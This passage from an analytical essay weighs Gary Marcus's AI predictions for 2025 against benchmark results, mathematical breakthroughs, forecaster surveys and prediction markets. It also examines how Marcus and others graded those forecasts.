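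It also did not last. In November 2026 Mowshowitz quoted results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's 2026 competition, whose winning programs run offline, reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, goes further. It puts the model in an interactive environment without stating the rules or the goal, so the model has to discover both by acting. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the task. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with it in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin,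 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with OpenAI's. The gap is a good reason not to credit the model alone with a perfect score, but 70% on unexplained environments is still a large improvement on the failures of 2025.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model looked like a "genuine advance". He felt vindicated that Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of each environment, since he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. But he complained that outsiders knew too little about how Astra worked to tell whether OpenAI had built in a symbolic component or the network had simply learned to write such descriptions. He said the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

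### Hard theorems and easy questions

The remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems", which Marcus quoted with approval in June 2025, is no longer true. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). By the end of November AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites a version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

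No training data contained these proofs. They arguably recombine known methods, but so does much of human mathematicians' work, and if "distribution" is defined broadly enough to include them, the idea that models fail outside it no longer predicts many failures. Marcus's narrower claim, that reasoning models improve most where developers can generate and check practice problems, has held up better, and formal proofs are among the easiest things to check.

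Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, instead built a benchmark of 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four closely related ones. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The simplest score, pass@1, is the success rate on single attempts. Pass@4 requires at least one success in four attempts, while pass^4 requires all four to succeed. The strictest score, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed on all four attempts at every prompt in a family.

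The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five reached 100% on the lenient family score, which requires only one success, so they lacked consistency. Independent errors would be enough to cause a drop of about this size, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The failure rate is still high for anyone who relies on a model to do a simple job repeatedly.

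Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five leading models had already answered incorrectly, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helps much less there than with text and symbols.

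## How did Marcus grade himself, and is the grade fair?

Marcus gave himself 16 out of 17 for his high-confidence predictions. He was right about unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors, but he worded those predictions so loosely that they were hard to get wrong. By early 2025, most people betting on the hallucination question also agreed with him. Nobody else can check the total, because he did not publish the individual grades.

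### The count

Marcus graded himself in one sentence of the December 2025 post that also contains his predictions for 2026. The grade follows a short review of the year, in which he wrote that AGI had not arrived, that GPT-5 was underwhelming and "didn't solve hallucinations", and that language models still weren't reliable. He also wrote that few AI companies apart from the chipmaker Nvidia were making a profit, that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had not become reliable either, and that no system had solved more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage.

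That covers about six of the 17 predictions. Marcus did not say which one had failed, and does not seem to have done so since. Some are hard to grade because they combine separate claims. One is both that the United States will continue to have very little regulation protecting consumers from generative AI and that much of the world will increasingly look to Europe for guidance. Marcus did not explain how he counts a prediction that is half right.

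He also gave no tally for the eight predictions he had made with medium or low confidence. At least one looks like a miss. Marcus had written that 2025 "could well be" the year in which the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, admitted that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He had been more open in his previous review, published with the 2025 list, where he said he had been "flat out wrong about investors" and had overstated how disillusioned people would become with AI in 2024.

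Marcus's grade is correct for the three predictions about errors. At the end of 2025, the best models still invented facts and failed at puzzles that many people can solve. His remark about GPT-5 is also true, though he leaves out how much GPT-5 had reduced factual errors in ordinary conversations. But he set no threshold for "continue to haunt" and named nobody to judge it.

The count also makes his record look broader than it is. The list has separate items for unreliability, hallucinations, reasoning errors and unreliable agents, but these largely share one cause. A model that makes things up or reasons badly is unreliable, and so is an agent that depends on it. Suppose Marcus was 90% sure of each item. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 66%. If a single cause decided them all, it would be 90%, and four successes would be no better evidence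 of his foresight than one. Treating them as one prediction changes his score from 16 out of 17 to 13 out of 14, assuming the miss was elsewhere, which is almost the same percentage but rests on less evidence.

### Habryka's review of the 2024 list

At Marcus's request, an outsider, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reviewed Marcus's previous list in 2025. It contained seven short predictions for 2024, posted in March 2024. Marcus considered all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two versions better described what had happened.

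| Prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score |
|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 |
| Price wars | 1 |
| Very little "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.25 |

Habryka thought that 4 out of 7 would also be reasonable and that 5 would be a stretch. But he called the prediction about hallucinations unambiguously true and saw no need to argue for it. Since a grader this harsh accepted the prediction for 2024, he would probably have accepted it for 2025 too.

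Marcus called the review "incredibly uncharitable" and accused Habryka of motivated reasoning. The zero for the second prediction annoyed him most. He said that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and that he had taken a risk by saying it was not. Habryka had counted the reasoning models, including o3, as a massive advance whatever OpenAI called them. The prediction's wording favors Habryka, because it mentions a massive advance first and GPT-5 only in brackets. But Marcus was right about what people expected. In January 2024 a prediction market had put the chance of GPT-5 appearing before 2025 at 76%.

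One participant in the discussion took Marcus's side on almost every item. Another advised him to write predictions precise enough to hold up even under a reading he would consider unfair, with numbers where possible. For example, he could have said that no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 through more pretraining as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But precise predictions are also easier to mark wrong. Marcus's range of 7 to 10 models was one of the few numbers on his list, and Habryka marked it down because he counted more than 20.

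Like Habryka, the creator of a market on Marcus's predictions for 2029 also had doubts, and called Marcus's grading of the 2024 list "somewhat debatable". The market was on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Its creator planned to settle it by some form of general consensus rather than rely on Marcus's grading.

### How surprising was the forecast?

Marcus deserves more credit for being right about hallucinations if other people expected the opposite, and some prominent people did. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz writes in *AI gets accurate* that Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this. Marcus later complained that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

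By that definition, both men could claim to have been right about 2025. GPT-5's reasoning model stayed well within Suleyman's limit in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with major errors in 4.8% of replies, but went far over it on SimpleQA, with 40% false answers.

Crovitz, whose company NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sources, predicted that in 2024 models would begin to stop making things up, because their developers' customers insisted on accuracy. In April 2024 Raza Habib, co-founder of the AI company Humanloop, predicted a solution "within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*). He reasoned that a language model's confidence matches its accuracy quite well until developers train it on human preferences, so they only had to find a way to preserve that match. That year ended in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and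 reported that it hallucinated more than o1.

These forecasts all date from 2023 or early 2024. By the time Marcus published his list, optimism had faded. Traders in Manifold's market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* had at one point put the chance at about a third, but in February 2025 they put it at 14%.

A logarithmic score shows how much a forecaster can gain over such a consensus. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Certainty in the right outcome scores 0, a forecast of 95% scores −0.05 and one of 50% scores −0.69. Marcus gave no percentages, so the 95% in this table is only an illustration.

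| Consensus that hallucinations would persist | Gain from saying 95%, if they persisted | Loss from saying 95%, if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 86% | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 2.30 |

A confident and correct forecast gained very little over the traders of February 2025. Marcus's prediction about GPT-5 would have gained far more. A 95% forecast that it would not appear in 2024 gains 1.38 over a market that thought this only 24% likely. Marcus had also allowed for a disappointing GPT-5, which made his version safer than the market's. By this measure, the GPT-5 prediction, which Habryka scored at zero, was among Marcus's best.

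The Manifold price is only a rough guide, because the traders disagreed about what "fixed" meant. One would have answered No if copying someone else's prompt could still produce a hallucination. Another thought a 95% reduction should count as Yes, which prompted the question "compared to what?" A third joked that even if models hallucinated only 1% of the time, Marcus would still be showing people the failures.

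Sixty-five people answered a more precise question in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023). The comparison was with GPT-4 at its release, and the deadline was 30 June 2025. The forecasters' combined estimate ended at a 10% chance of Yes, and the answer was No. But their estimates over the whole two years scored −85.7, where saying 50% throughout scores zero, so they must have thought Yes more likely than No for a good part of that time. A confident No would have been bold in 2023 but close to the consensus by the end.

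Marcus could have written something similar for 2025:

> There is a 90% probability that no model OpenAI releases in 2025 will, in OpenAI's published results, answer at least 40% of SimpleQA questions correctly and fewer than 22% incorrectly without web search.

The 22% is half of o1's rate, and the minimum for correct answers prevents a model from succeeding just by declining to answer. The prediction would have held on the results OpenAI published with GPT-5. But GPT-5 met both conditions when Kalai and colleagues had it answer every question twice as a safeguard, so the prediction could have failed if OpenAI had built that into the product. A similar prediction about ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with o3 as the baseline, would have failed.

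### Forecasters who gave numbers

Marcus knew of people who were making predictions of this kind. At the end of his list he recommended a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, as having "specific and interesting questions" about 2025. The 421 people who took part were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI, a research group, later compared their median forecasts with the results:

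| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's forecasters came close on mathematics, overshot on software and badly underestimated hacking and revenue. Anyone can measure these errors, and Epoch AI could look for their causes in the reasons some participants had given. Marcus's phrase "continue to haunt" can't be assessed in this way. But the survey didn't ask about hallucinations, so it doesn't show that these forecasters would have done better than Marcus on that subject. The revenue figures also don't refute his prediction that AI profits would be modest or nonexistent, because a company's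 sales can grow rapidly while it loses money.

Forecasters can grade their own work strictly when they have given numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that they had helped to write. They found that progress on the measures they had predicted was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

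Most other forecasters erred in the opposite direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that almost everyone had expected too little progress, and judged that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd had underestimated progress himself. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did much worse. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054.

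This counts against Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's forecast about AI mathematicians as "pure fantasy", which Todd also mentions, but not against Marcus's prediction about hallucinations, where Habib and Crovitz had expected too much. Many of Todd's examples are mathematics and coding tests. Marcus had expected the most improvement in those areas, but far less than there was.

### Marcus in late 2026

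By autumn 2026 Marcus no longer dismissed AI's achievements in mathematics, but he doubted they would carry over to other fields. When OpenAI released a large set of new results in October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao on OpenAI's giant math* that the system might be a "legitimate step toward AGI", but might equally not generalize at all beyond fields where a computer can verify the answer. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate.

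In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing". But he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that the work relied on the proof checker Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus said he had predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

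Marcus's main complaints had become financial and political. In September he called for a public boycott of generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) accused the leading companies of doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent, although he does not worry much about human extinction. In his November post about a collapse in AI stocks, he allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving" but doubted that reliability would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. Nine days later, writing about the Riemann proof, he said that AI still wasn't trustworthy enough for many applications, but did not say how reliable it would have to be.
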